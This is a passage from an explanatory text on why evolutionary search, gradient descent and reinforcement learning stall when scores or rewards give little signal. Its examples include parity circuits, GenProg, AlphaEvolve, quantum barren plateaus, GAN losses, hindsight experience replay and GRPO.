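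Parity circuits, which output 1 if an odd number of their inputs are 1, are an extreme case. Any circuit that ignores one of the inputs gets exactly half of the cases right, because flipping that input changes the correct answer but not the output. With ten inputs, a circuit that correctly combines nine of them scores 512 out of 1,024, the same as one that always outputs 0. The score gives the search no guidance, but a different encoding can still make the problem easier. If XOR gates are available, nine of them solve the problem. If the designer allows only AND, OR and NAND gates, each XOR takes three gates, for a total of 27, and the search has to drift much further without guidance.

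Weise, Chiong and Tang (2012), in *Evolutionary Optimization*, explain why it is difficult to tell how much of a failed search is due to the objective and how much to the encoding. An evolutionary algorithm moves between designs that are one mutation apart, and the encoding and search operators determine which designs are neighbors in this sense. The same objective can therefore be smooth under one encoding and rugged under another.

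Hodan and colleagues kept the usual encoding but changed the mutation operator. Ordinary mutation picks a gene's new value at random, whereas theirs uses the signals inside the circuit to work out the best value. Their method evolved five-bit multipliers in less than an hour on a single processor thread. The objective and the large design space had therefore been obstacles mainly to random mutation. The new method is not a black-box search, though, because it uses the circuit's internal signals as well as its score.

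A search can also start from a circuit that already works. Vesselin Vassilev, Dominic Job and Julian Miller (2000) started with a conventional four-bit multiplier with 64 gates and let the search drift among correct circuits until it found one with 57. This avoids the difficult part of the problem, finding a correct circuit, but it requires that someone has already designed one.

### GenProg and random search

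GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, searches for fixes to bugs in existing software. Each candidate fix is a list of edits that delete statements or insert statements copied from elsewhere in the program. GenProg scores each candidate by how many tests the edited program passes, with extra weight for the tests that expose the bug. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real programs.

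Yuhua Qi and colleagues (2014), in *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair*, asked whether evolution was contributing anything. Their program, RSRepair, generated edits at random and ignored the scores of earlier attempts. They compared it with GenProg on 24 bugs from seven programs, and random search did better on 23 of them. It needed fewer candidate patches and ran fewer tests. Random search ran fewer tests partly because it can discard a patch as soon as one test fails, while a search guided by scores has to run enough tests to calculate each score. That doesn't explain why GenProg also needed more patches.

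A count of passed tests gives poor guidance because a half-repaired program often passes no more tests than the original. Suppose a function that copies text reserves space for one character too few, and its loop also stops one character early. Only one test out of 100 checks the last character, so the program passes 99. Correcting only the reserved space leaves the score at 99, while correcting only the loop makes the program write past the end of that space, which may crash it and make it fail dozens of tests. Comparing the output with the correct text character by character wouldn't help either, because correcting only the reserved space doesn't change the output.

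Wilkerson and Tauritz warn that adding a single "partially satisfied" level to a requirement doesn't help evolution much. When only one test detects a bug, there isn't even a partial level, because the test either passes or fails.

If one edit can repair the program, there are no intermediate steps for a score to guide, so random search is a reasonable method. With 10,000 possible edits, it would find the right one after about 5,000 attempts on average if it never repeated an edit. If the repair needs two edits, there are about 50 million possible pairs. Guidance would then be much more valuable, but the number of passed tests may not provide any.

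Incomplete tests can also lead a program repair system to the wrong fix. Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*, examined GenProg's patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs. Most of the other patches were equivalent to deleting functionality.

### The artificial ant

A search guided by a more finely graded score can also fail to beat random search. The artificial ant is a standard test problem for genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. The ant moves on a 32-by-32 grid with 89 pieces of food along a winding trail with gaps. Its program can check for food ahead, move forward, and turn left or right, and the program repeats until time runs out. The score is the number of pieces eaten.

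In *Why Ants Are Hard* (1998), William Langdon and Riccardo Poli enumerated short programs and sampled longer ones at random. They found many plateaus in the fitness landscape, separated by deep valleys. The problem was also deceptive in Goldberg's sense, because the pieces of the simplest solutions had to be large before they scored above average. Selection therefore tended to discard smaller pieces. Published results from genetic programming, hill climbing and simulated annealing (hill climbing that sometimes accepts worse designs) were not much better than random search.

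The share of programs that solved the problem changed only slowly as programs got longer. So although allowing longer programs enormously increases the number of candidates, it makes little difference to how many a random search has to try to find a solution.

If fitness is the amount of food eaten, an ant can score well without following the trail, for example by sweeping across the grid. In *Better Trained Ants*, Langdon and Poli changed the task so that the ant had to eat the food in roughly the right order, and genetic programming then performed about three times better. This improvement provides an estimate of how much the original objective contributed to the difficulty, and suggests that much of the rest came from how small changes to a program affect its behaviour.

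### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes to a program usually break it or make no difference. Since 2023, several systems have instead used language models to propose the changes, while keeping the rest of the evolutionary loop. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits FunSearch, an early example, with one of the first results on open problems driven by a language model. FunSearch evolved programs that construct large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, and found better rules for packing objects into bins.

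*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares FunSearch with its successor, AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolves up to 20 lines of code and uses millions of samples from a language model, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples. The researchers tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several, and they also reported its failures.

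In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a mathematical object instead of constructing one directly. The evaluator runs each program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. One slow request to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick tests.

Using programs as candidates may also make the fitness landscape easier to search. Georgiev and colleagues point out that many of the best mathematical objects can be described by short programs, and that many different programs can produce the same object. A problem with only one acceptable object can therefore have many acceptable programs. Many of the irregular objects that would trap an ordinary search, on the other hand, may have no simple program.

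### Choosing a score for AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve does best when the score is smooth enough to climb, and sometimes struggles otherwise. Their example is the question of whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch each other. They could have counted the touching cylinders, but a random arrangement almost never has two cylinders that touch exactly, so nearly every early candidate would have scored zero. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the researchers minimised

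Σ (2 − *d*ᵢⱼ)²,

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the axes of cylinders *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs. They report that this made the search faster and more successful. It reached a value of about 10⁻²³ within two hours, close enough to zero for mathematicians to attempt an exact proof.

When researchers used AlphaEvolve to pack shapes into the smallest possible container, they allowed the shapes to overlap and had it minimise the container's size plus a penalty proportional to the overlap. This helped AlphaEvolve find better ways to pack 11 and 12 hexagons into a larger hexagon. For a problem about packing squares into a square, they instead gave every invalid arrangement a score of minus infinity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known arrangements for seven numbers of squares between 10 and 50, but did not match them for some larger numbers.

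They didn't test a graded penalty on the same problem, so it is unclear whether the infinite penalty caused the failure. They also used an infinite penalty for overlaps in a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for every grid whose side length is a square number. The score for that problem still gave partial credit for leaving the right number of uncovered squares in each row and column.

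A smooth score can also be wrong. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest possible number of triangles in a network for every density of connections. Georgiev and colleagues plotted the networks it found as points, joined them with straight lines, and asked it to minimise the area underneath. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so straight lines between well-chosen points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve found such points and got a smaller area than the one under the true curve. The researchers noticed because the correct answer was already known. They replaced the lines with bounds that can't pass below the true curve, and the search then converged on the correct solution.

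### Where AlphaEvolve stalled

The clearest stall came when AlphaEvolve worked on a problem whose best possible result mathematicians already knew. It had to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every *d*th term stays between −2 and 2, for every step size *d*. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. The score was the length of the opening stretch that met this condition, plus a fraction for how close the next term came to meeting it. Without advice, AlphaEvolve reached about 200 terms before progress slowed.

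Georgiev and colleagues then suggested sequences that are multiplicative or nearly so. In a multiplicative sequence, the term at position *mn* equals the product of the terms at positions *m* and *n* whenever *m* and *n* have no common factor. With this advice, the search reached 380 terms in the same time. But the longest exactly multiplicative sequence has only 344 terms, so the advice that helped AlphaEvolve early on may also have kept it among sequences that offer few ways to reach 1,160 terms. The score could have had a similar effect, since it rewards a long opening stretch even if that stretch can't be extended much further.

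Other searches also did poorly until researchers supplied information that the score didn't provide. AlphaEvolve couldn't improve the record for difference bases, small sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to some limit. After the researchers gave it code for a known construction, it lowered the record from 2.6571 to 2.6390 (lower is better). When it searched for small sets of points with a particular geometric property, it found much smaller ones as soon as they told it that a certain size was possible, even though they didn't tell it how to reach that size.

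These hints changed which programs the language model was likely to propose, without changing the objective or the set of possible programs. They give designers another way to rescue a stalled search, but they work best for those who already know a lot about the problem. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a subject expert used it.

Failures on open problems are harder to interpret. With eight cylinders instead of seven, AlphaEvolve couldn't get the sum below 0.003. But the cylinders would have to satisfy 28 conditions with only 26 adjustable quantities, so there may be no solution. AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures, but these may not exist either.

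Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Other ways of using language models may suit some of those problems better. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* lists several examples from 2026, including a long-standing problem about routes through a network that Donald Knuth solved with help from Claude Opus 4.6.

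## Losses that give gradient descent almost nothing to follow

Gradient descent loses its advantage over black-box search when the slope of the loss is zero, or so small that rounding and sampling errors hide it.

### Classification error and its substitutes

Suppose a model labels emails as spam or not spam, and its loss is the number of mistakes it makes. The model gives each email a number *s* and calls it spam if *s* is above zero. The number of mistakes changes only when some email's *s* crosses zero, and a tiny change in the weights almost never causes that. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even when the model gets most emails wrong.

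Practitioners instead train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. The model turns *s* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) that the email is spam, and the loss for a spam email is −ln *p*. The table shows how steeply three losses change with *s* for one spam email.

| *s* | *p* | Mistake count | Squared error, (1 − *p*)² | Cross-entropy, −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
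| −10 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00009 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.00009 | 0.007 |

Squared error is smooth too, but its slope is as small for an email the model gets badly wrong (*s* = −10) as for one it gets right (*s* = 5). Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that cross-entropy works well because its slope approaches zero only once the classifier has the right answer.

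A surrogate loss can rank models differently than the designer would. Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on each of two emails, and another gives it 0.99 and 0.45. The first makes no mistakes and the second makes one, but the second has the lower total cross-entropy, 0.81 against 1.35.

Smoothing doesn't always produce a usable slope. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a model whose output passed through a staircase function with 55 steps. When they replaced each step with a smooth curve, training was slow and sometimes failed completely, because it could start on a wide stretch that was still nearly flat. An update rule that did not follow the gradient solved the problem efficiently.

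### Learning a parity from examples

In other problems the loss is smooth, but its slope gives almost no information about the answer. In the parity problem, each input is a string of *d* random bits, and the label is +1 if a hidden subset of those bits contains an even number of 1s and −1 otherwise. The learner has to predict the labels of new inputs from labeled examples, and the hidden subset could be any of 2ᵈ possibilities.

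Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer wide enough to represent any of these functions. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as *d* increased, and at around 30 bits the network was still no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

They proved a bound that explains the failure. For the squared loss, we can derive it in three steps:

1. Let *h*(*x*) be the correct label for input *x*, *p*(*x*) the network's output, and *g*(*x*) the rate at which that output changes with one particular weight. If the loss is ½(*p* − *h*)², its slope for that weight is the average of *p* · *g* minus the average of *h* · *g*. Only the second average depends on the hidden subset.
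2. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. If we treat each function as a list of its 2ᵈ labels, the lists are therefore perpendicular to each other.
3. The average of *h* · *g* measures how much of *g* points in the direction of *h*. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these amounts, added up over all 2ᵈ directions, equal the average of *g*². For a randomly chosen subset, the expected square is therefore the average of *g*² divided by 2ᵈ.

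Adding up the weights gives a variance of at most *G*²/2ᵈ, where *G*² is an upper bound on the average squared size of the network's own gradient. The part of the slope that depends on the answer is the square root of this, or about *G*/2^(*d*/2). With 30 bits, that is about *G*/33,000. Training estimates the slope from a sample of inputs, and the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so a single step would need roughly a billion examples to distinguish this part from the error.

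Each example gives an equation about which bits belong to the subset, and ordinary algebra can solve a 30-bit problem from about 32 examples on average. Averaging the gradient over many inputs hides this information.

### What the parity result assumes

The bound holds for any network with a limited gradient, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid it. But the bound applies only when the subset is random and unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the task if the designer knows that every bit counts.

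The theory explains why ordinary training fails on parity, but a small signal doesn't prove that every method that uses gradients must fail. The proof of failure assumes that the algorithm receives each gradient with a tiny error, which can be far smaller than a computer's rounding error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the result does not rule out success with stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples or small batches. The right algorithm can reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

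The problem is also easier if the subset is small. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need on the order of *d*ᵏ⁻¹ gradient steps to learn a parity of *k* bits out of *d*, when *k* is at least 2. Researchers have proved this only under specific assumptions. If the conjecture holds, a network given 100 bits would need around 100 steps to learn a parity of two bits, 10,000 for three and 10¹⁸ for ten.

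### Supplying the intermediate steps

Splitting the task into parts can restore the signal that gradient descent needs. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network *k* small images, each containing a sloping line. The correct output was +1 if an even number of lines sloped downwards and −1 otherwise. When they trained only on this final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images and failed completely for three. When they also told it which way each line sloped, it learned longer sequences with 2,500 training iterations instead of 20,000.

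Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the signal and noise in the gradients at the start of training and found that the signal almost vanished once there were three images. An earlier study of a similar task had instead attributed the difficulty to local minima.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They break a parity of *k* bits into a tree in which each result depends on only two earlier values. With eight bits, the first level has the parities of four pairs, the next combines these into two results, and the last gives the answer. Thirty bits have 435 possible pairs but about a billion possible subsets, so the same bound allows a far larger signal.

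At first, the training data include every intermediate result. Huang and colleagues then remove one level of the tree at a time, and each layer of the network takes over one level of the calculation. After log₂ *k* stages, the network gives the answer directly. They prove that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with input length, whereas gradient methods with limited precision can't learn the task from the final answers alone with polynomially many examples. The proof uses a simplified transformer with one layer for each level, a specially designed attention pattern and weights rounded to whole numbers.

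Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove a similar result for a one-layer network trained by removing the steps one at a time. They also ran experiments on a related task, keeping a running total that wraps around like a clock, and found that as the networks learned to skip more steps, they became less accurate on inputs unlike the training data.

The intermediate steps don't have to come in a fixed order. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned parities from worked examples that took the bits in different orders, and the data and training time needed grew roughly in proportion to *k*. But whoever writes the worked examples has to know which bits matter, so this method can't by itself find an unknown solution.

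### Two costs for the same quantum circuit

A variational quantum algorithm searches for good settings of a quantum circuit. The quantum computer runs the circuit, and an ordinary computer uses the measured results to adjust the settings. In many such searches, the slope of the objective, usually called the cost, shrinks exponentially as the circuit grows. Researchers call this a barren plateau.

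*Cost Function Dependent Barren Plateaus in Shallow Parametrized Quantum Circuits* (Cerezo, Sone and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that we can work out by hand. All *n* qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, start at 0. The circuit rotates qubit *i* by an angle θᵢ, and measuring that qubit then gives 0 with probability cos²(θᵢ/2). The goal is for every qubit to give 0, so the solution is to set every angle to zero.

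The global cost is the probability that at least one qubit gives 1:

*C*_G = 1 − cos²(θ₁/2) · cos²(θ₂/2) · … · cos²(θₙ/2).

The local cost is the expected share of qubits that give 1:

*C*_L = 1 − (1/*n*) · [cos²(θ₁/2) + … + cos²(θₙ/2)].

Both costs are zero when every qubit is certain to give 0, and positive otherwise. To compare their slopes, we assume each angle is equally likely to take any value from −π to π.

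1. The slope of cos²(θ/2) is −½ sin θ. Its average is 0, and its average square is ¼ · ½ = 1/8.
2. The slope of the local cost for θ₁ is sin θ₁/(2*n*). Its variance is therefore 1/(8*n*²).
3. The slope of the global cost for θ₁ is ½ sin θ₁ multiplied by cos²(θᵢ/2) for each of the other *n* − 1 qubits. Since cos²(θ/2) = (1 + cos θ)/2, its average square is (1 + ½)/4 = 3/8.
4. The angles are independent, so we can multiply these averages. The variance of the global slope is (1/8)(3/8)ⁿ⁻¹.

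| Qubits | Variance of global slope | Variance of local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10⁻²² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The computer can only estimate a cost by running the circuit many times. With 20 qubits and random angles, the probability that every qubit gives 0 averages 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. With 1,000 runs per estimate, more than 99.9% of random settings will get a measured global cost of exactly 1. The same 1,000 runs measure the local cost with a standard error of at most 0.0035, small enough to detect its typical slope of about 0.018.

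The global cost multiplies the qubits' probabilities of success, like the delivery drone's score earlier, while the local cost gives partial credit for each qubit. But the local cost measures overall success less directly. If each of 20 qubits independently gives 0 with 95% probability, the local cost is only 0.05, but all 20 give 0 only 36% of the time.

Cerezo and colleagues also proved results for circuits in which neighbouring qubits interact. Global costs have barren plateaus even when these circuits have few layers. With local costs, the slope shrinks only polynomially if the number of layers grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of qubits. In much deeper circuits, local costs have barren plateaus too.

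### Why gradient-free search doesn't escape

Some researchers hoped that methods which compare costs at distant points, without using the slope, could avoid barren plateaus. Arrasmith, Cerezo and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of barren plateaus on gradient-free optimization*, proved that such methods run into the same problem. The difference in cost between two points is the sum of all the small changes along the line between them. If the slope is tiny almost everywhere, that sum is tiny too. They show that its variance is at most

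*m*² · *L*² · *F*,

where *m* is the number of settings, *L* is the distance between the points and *F* is the limit on the variance of the slope. *F* shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, while *m* and *L* grow only polynomially in practical circuits, so moving further can't make up for the lack of slope. Without an exponential number of measurements, noise decides every comparison, and the search becomes a random walk.

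They tested three gradient-free methods on simulated circuits of 5 to 11 qubits. They used a local cost, but the circuits were deep enough to have plateaus anyway. To separate the effect of the plateau from the difficulty of finding the exact solution, they required each method only to lower the cost to 0.4. The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of qubits for Powell's method and even faster for Nelder-Mead. The results for COBYLA were irregular but consistent with at least exponential growth. The number also grew exponentially for gradient descent.

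These results apply to searches that start at random points. A search that starts close enough to a solution may still find a slope to follow, but the designer then needs to know roughly where the solution is.

### Quantum plateaus since 2023

The 2025 review *Variational quantum computing for quantum simulation* reports that researchers widely consider barren plateaus the biggest barrier to using variational quantum algorithms on larger problems.

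Avoiding barren plateaus may remove the reason for using a quantum computer. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, argue that plateaus arise because the space of quantum states is enormous. Known remedies confine the problem to a small part of that space, which an ordinary computer can often simulate, sometimes after a quantum device has supplied some initial data. The 20-qubit example is an extreme case because its qubits never interact, so the formulas above are enough to calculate both costs. The paper examines many common circuits one by one, but it doesn't prove that every circuit without plateaus is easy to simulate.

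*Defeating Barren Plateaus with Task-Aligned Symmetry* (2026) studies circuits that share the task's symmetries as a remedy, and *Challenges in Barren Plateau Mitigation with Dynamic Parameterized Quantum Circuits* (2026) examines the difficulties of another approach.

### When a generator's critic is too good

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator takes an image and outputs *D*, the estimated probability that the image is real. In the version its inventors analysed, the generator minimises ln(1 − *D*) for the images it produces.

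This loss gives the generator the weakest gradient when its images most need improvement. If the discriminator computes *D* from a raw score *s* using the same formula as the spam model, the slope of ln(1 − *D*) with respect to *s* is −*D*. Early in training, fake images are easy to spot, so *D* is close to 0 for them. If *D* is 0.001, the slope is only −0.001.

The original paper, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), suggested fixing this by having the generator minimise −ln *D* instead. The slope of this loss is −(1 − *D*), which has a size of 0.999 in the same situation. The change keeps the same equilibrium between the two networks. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) notes that the original paper's experiments used this second loss, so the version with the vanishing slope served mainly for theoretical analysis.

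Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found a deeper cause. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 colour image can only produce images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space. Real images probably lie on a low-dimensional surface too, and two such surfaces barely overlap. A perfect discriminator can then output 0 around every fake and 1 around every real image, so small changes to a fake don't change its output.

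Arjovsky and Bottou tested this by freezing a partly trained generator and training a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. Within 4,000 iterations, the generator's gradient under the first loss had fallen by up to five orders of magnitude. Under −ln *D* the gradient grew instead, but it became so noisy that following it made the images noticeably worse. They also showed that this loss barely penalizes a generator for leaving out whole types of image.

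A one-dimensional example shows how the first loss can be flat almost everywhere. Suppose all the real data are at 0 and all the generated data are at θ. With a perfect discriminator, the generator in effect minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is ln 2 for every θ except 0. A generator that misses by 0.001 therefore scores the same as one that misses by 1,000. Arjovsky and Bottou discuss two remedies. One adds noise to both the real and generated data so that they overlap. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the generated data would have to move to match the real data. In this example it is |θ|, which decreases as θ moves towards 0 from any starting point.

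Later losses also changed what the discriminator compares. In *The relativistic discriminator*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) had the discriminator estimate whether a real image is more realistic than a generated one, and reported more stable training. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) combined this idea with regularisation that limits how sharply the discriminator can change. They proved that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution. Their simplified model did without the usual training tricks and still beat StyleGAN2, a well-known earlier GAN, on several image collections.

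### A correct optimum without a usable slope

Each original loss had its optimum at what the designers wanted: zero mistakes, the correct parity, a circuit that always gives 0, or a generator that matches the real data. The searches failed because the gradient vanished or carried almost no information about the solution.

Cross-entropy, the local quantum cost and the Wasserstein distance provide a slope even when nobody knows the solution. But the repair for hidden parity required knowing the hidden subset, because someone first had to work out the intermediate results from it.

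## Rewards too rare for reinforcement learning

The bootstrap problem from evolutionary robotics also occurs in reinforcement learning when only full success earns a reward and the untrained agent never succeeds. Most remedies either extract information from failures or arrange for a few early successes.

### Learning from the wrong target

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem with a simple task. The agent starts with a random string of *n* bits and can see a random target string. Each move flips one bit, and the agent has *n* moves to reach the target. The reward for each move is 0 if it reaches the target and −1 otherwise.

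The agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each possible move. This worked for strings of up to 13 bits and failed for longer ones. An agent that hasn't learned to use the target visits at most *n* + 1 strings per attempt, so its chance of hitting the target is at most (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ. That is about one in 585 for 13 bits and one in 27 billion for 40.

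The task differs from a needle-in-a-haystack search because the agent can see the target. A simple rule, flipping any bit that doesn't match the target, would solve the task for strings of any length. But with long strings, the agent would have to discover this rule from rewards that are always −1.

Hindsight experience replay stores a second copy of each attempt, in which the target is the string that the agent actually reached. Suppose the target is 1111 and an attempt takes the agent from 0000 to 1010, so every move earns −1. In the second copy the target is 1010, so the last move earns 0. The network takes the target as one of its inputs, so what it learns about reaching 1010 also helps with other targets. With this change, the same algorithm solved strings of up to 50 bits, a space of about 10¹⁵ strings. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that a bonus for visiting new strings would not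 have helped, because there are too many strings to explore.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. A standard algorithm for continuous movements solved none of these tasks without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. To help the arm learn to lift, they started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper, but later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

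"Hindsight Experience Replay" reports that training failed on every task, with or without relabelling, when the pass/fail reward was replaced with one based on distance to the target. The paper suggests that the distance reward differed too much from the condition for success, and that it also punished clumsy pushes, so some agents learned not to touch the box. A theorem from 1999 identifies extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, but a reward can meet the theorem's conditions and still guide the agent badly.

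*Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the bits with a point that moves through a *K*-dimensional box, and found that relabelling's performance fell drastically as *K* grew. The agent had to come within 0.1 of the target in a box with sides of length 2. If we measure distance in a straight line, the target region fills about 0.8% of a two-dimensional box but only 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ of a ten-dimensional one.

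The method also works only if every failed attempt achieves some other goal of the same kind. A box that misses its target still ends up in a position that could have been the goal, but a wrong answer to a maths problem is rarely the right answer to another problem worth solving.

### Games with a distant first reward

For years, the standard example of a reward that an agent almost never finds came from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to the game's first reward: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, avoid an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a key. Deep Q-learning with occasional random moves still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

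Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations helped in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with such a bonus had seen 15 rooms after 50 million frames, compared with two for an agent without it. Each level has only 24 rooms, so an agent that keeps looking for new ones can find the rewards. A 50-bit string has far too many possible values for an agent to find a reward this way.

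*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues reported that a later version scored 43,791 on average, against 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, never earned a reward on this task in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the controllers trained on those examples succeeded in 99% of trials.

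This result depended on two things that a designer can't always provide. Go-Explore returned to earlier situations by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which nobody can do with a real robot. It also grouped similar situations into cells, as MAP-Elites does, and for the robot arm the researchers used their knowledge of the task to choose the grouping.

### How a language model learns from a group of attempts

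Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The model writes *G* separate answers to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation.
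4. It adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose one of 16 answers is correct. Then μ is 1/16, or 0.0625, and σ is about 0.242. The correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26, so the update strongly favours the correct one.

If all 16 answers are wrong, μ is 0 and so is every *r*ᵢ − μ. The standard deviation is also 0, which would make the formula 0/0, so by convention the algorithm sets all the advantages to 0. The rewards then produce no update, and the same happens if all 16 answers are correct. Giving failures −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because the average falls by the same amount. Many versions of GRPO include a separate penalty for moving too far from the original model. This penalty can still change the weights, but it contains no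 information about how to solve the problem.

If the model answers correctly with probability *p*, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

Strictly, we should also subtract *p*ᴳ, the chance that every answer is correct, but this is negligible on hard problems. For groups of 16:

| Success rate per answer, *p* | Chance of at least one success | Average answers needed |
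|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,008 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,008 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 1,000,008 |

The last column gives the total number of answers the model has to generate, across all groups, to get a group that contains a success. For small *p* this is close to 1/*p*, the number that plain random sampling needs, so GRPO has no advantage over random search until the first success. Larger groups don't help much, because a group with four times as many answers is at most about four times as likely to contain a success.

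### A graph search that starts at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what can get training started when none of the model's answers succeed. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1.5 billion weights, a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given node at the end of one branch. The hard version of the task has ten branches, each ten nodes long.

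A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would be right one time in ten. The original model never produced a correct path, which suggests it couldn't follow a long branch reliably.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods, and all of them stayed at zero. One was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Another, VinePPO, tries to identify which steps of an answer were useful. It has the model finish the answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and credits the step with the change in the success rate. But when every continuation fails, the change is 0 − 0, so every step's reward is zero, just like the original reward.

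Rewarding Progress has a different model finish the answers. The helper models used for this could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and around half of the steps received some credit. The trained model still never succeeded and often repeated characters or words, so a reward signal can vary from step to step without teaching the model anything useful. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the helpers behaved too differently from the model being trained. The fourth method tries to make the model produce at least one correct answer in a batch, which should encourage variety. With this method, the model also produced repetitive text, or training stayed stable and the model learned nothing.

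All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the original model was right about 20% of the time. The implementations could therefore train the model when it had some successes to learn from.

Prakash and Buvanesh then returned to Dr. GRPO and added easier graphs to the training data, in equal proportions:

| Easier graphs added | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
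| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Model learned to solve them |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No improvement |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No improvement |
| All three kinds | Model learned to solve them |

With two-branch graphs, the model often checked only two branches before answering, which isn't enough when there are ten. With two-node branches, it could look up the answer directly in the list of connections, and it never learned to go back and try another branch. The five-by-five graphs, like the hard ones, required it to follow a branch to the end and try others if necessary. A model trained only on five-by-five graphs could solve about 65% of the hard ones.

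Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every available level of difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which levels will help. Their evidence comes from one mixture, one small model and one kind of puzzle. The method also requires easier versions of the task that the model sometimes solves and that need the same skills as the hard one.

### Partial credit first, then pass/fail

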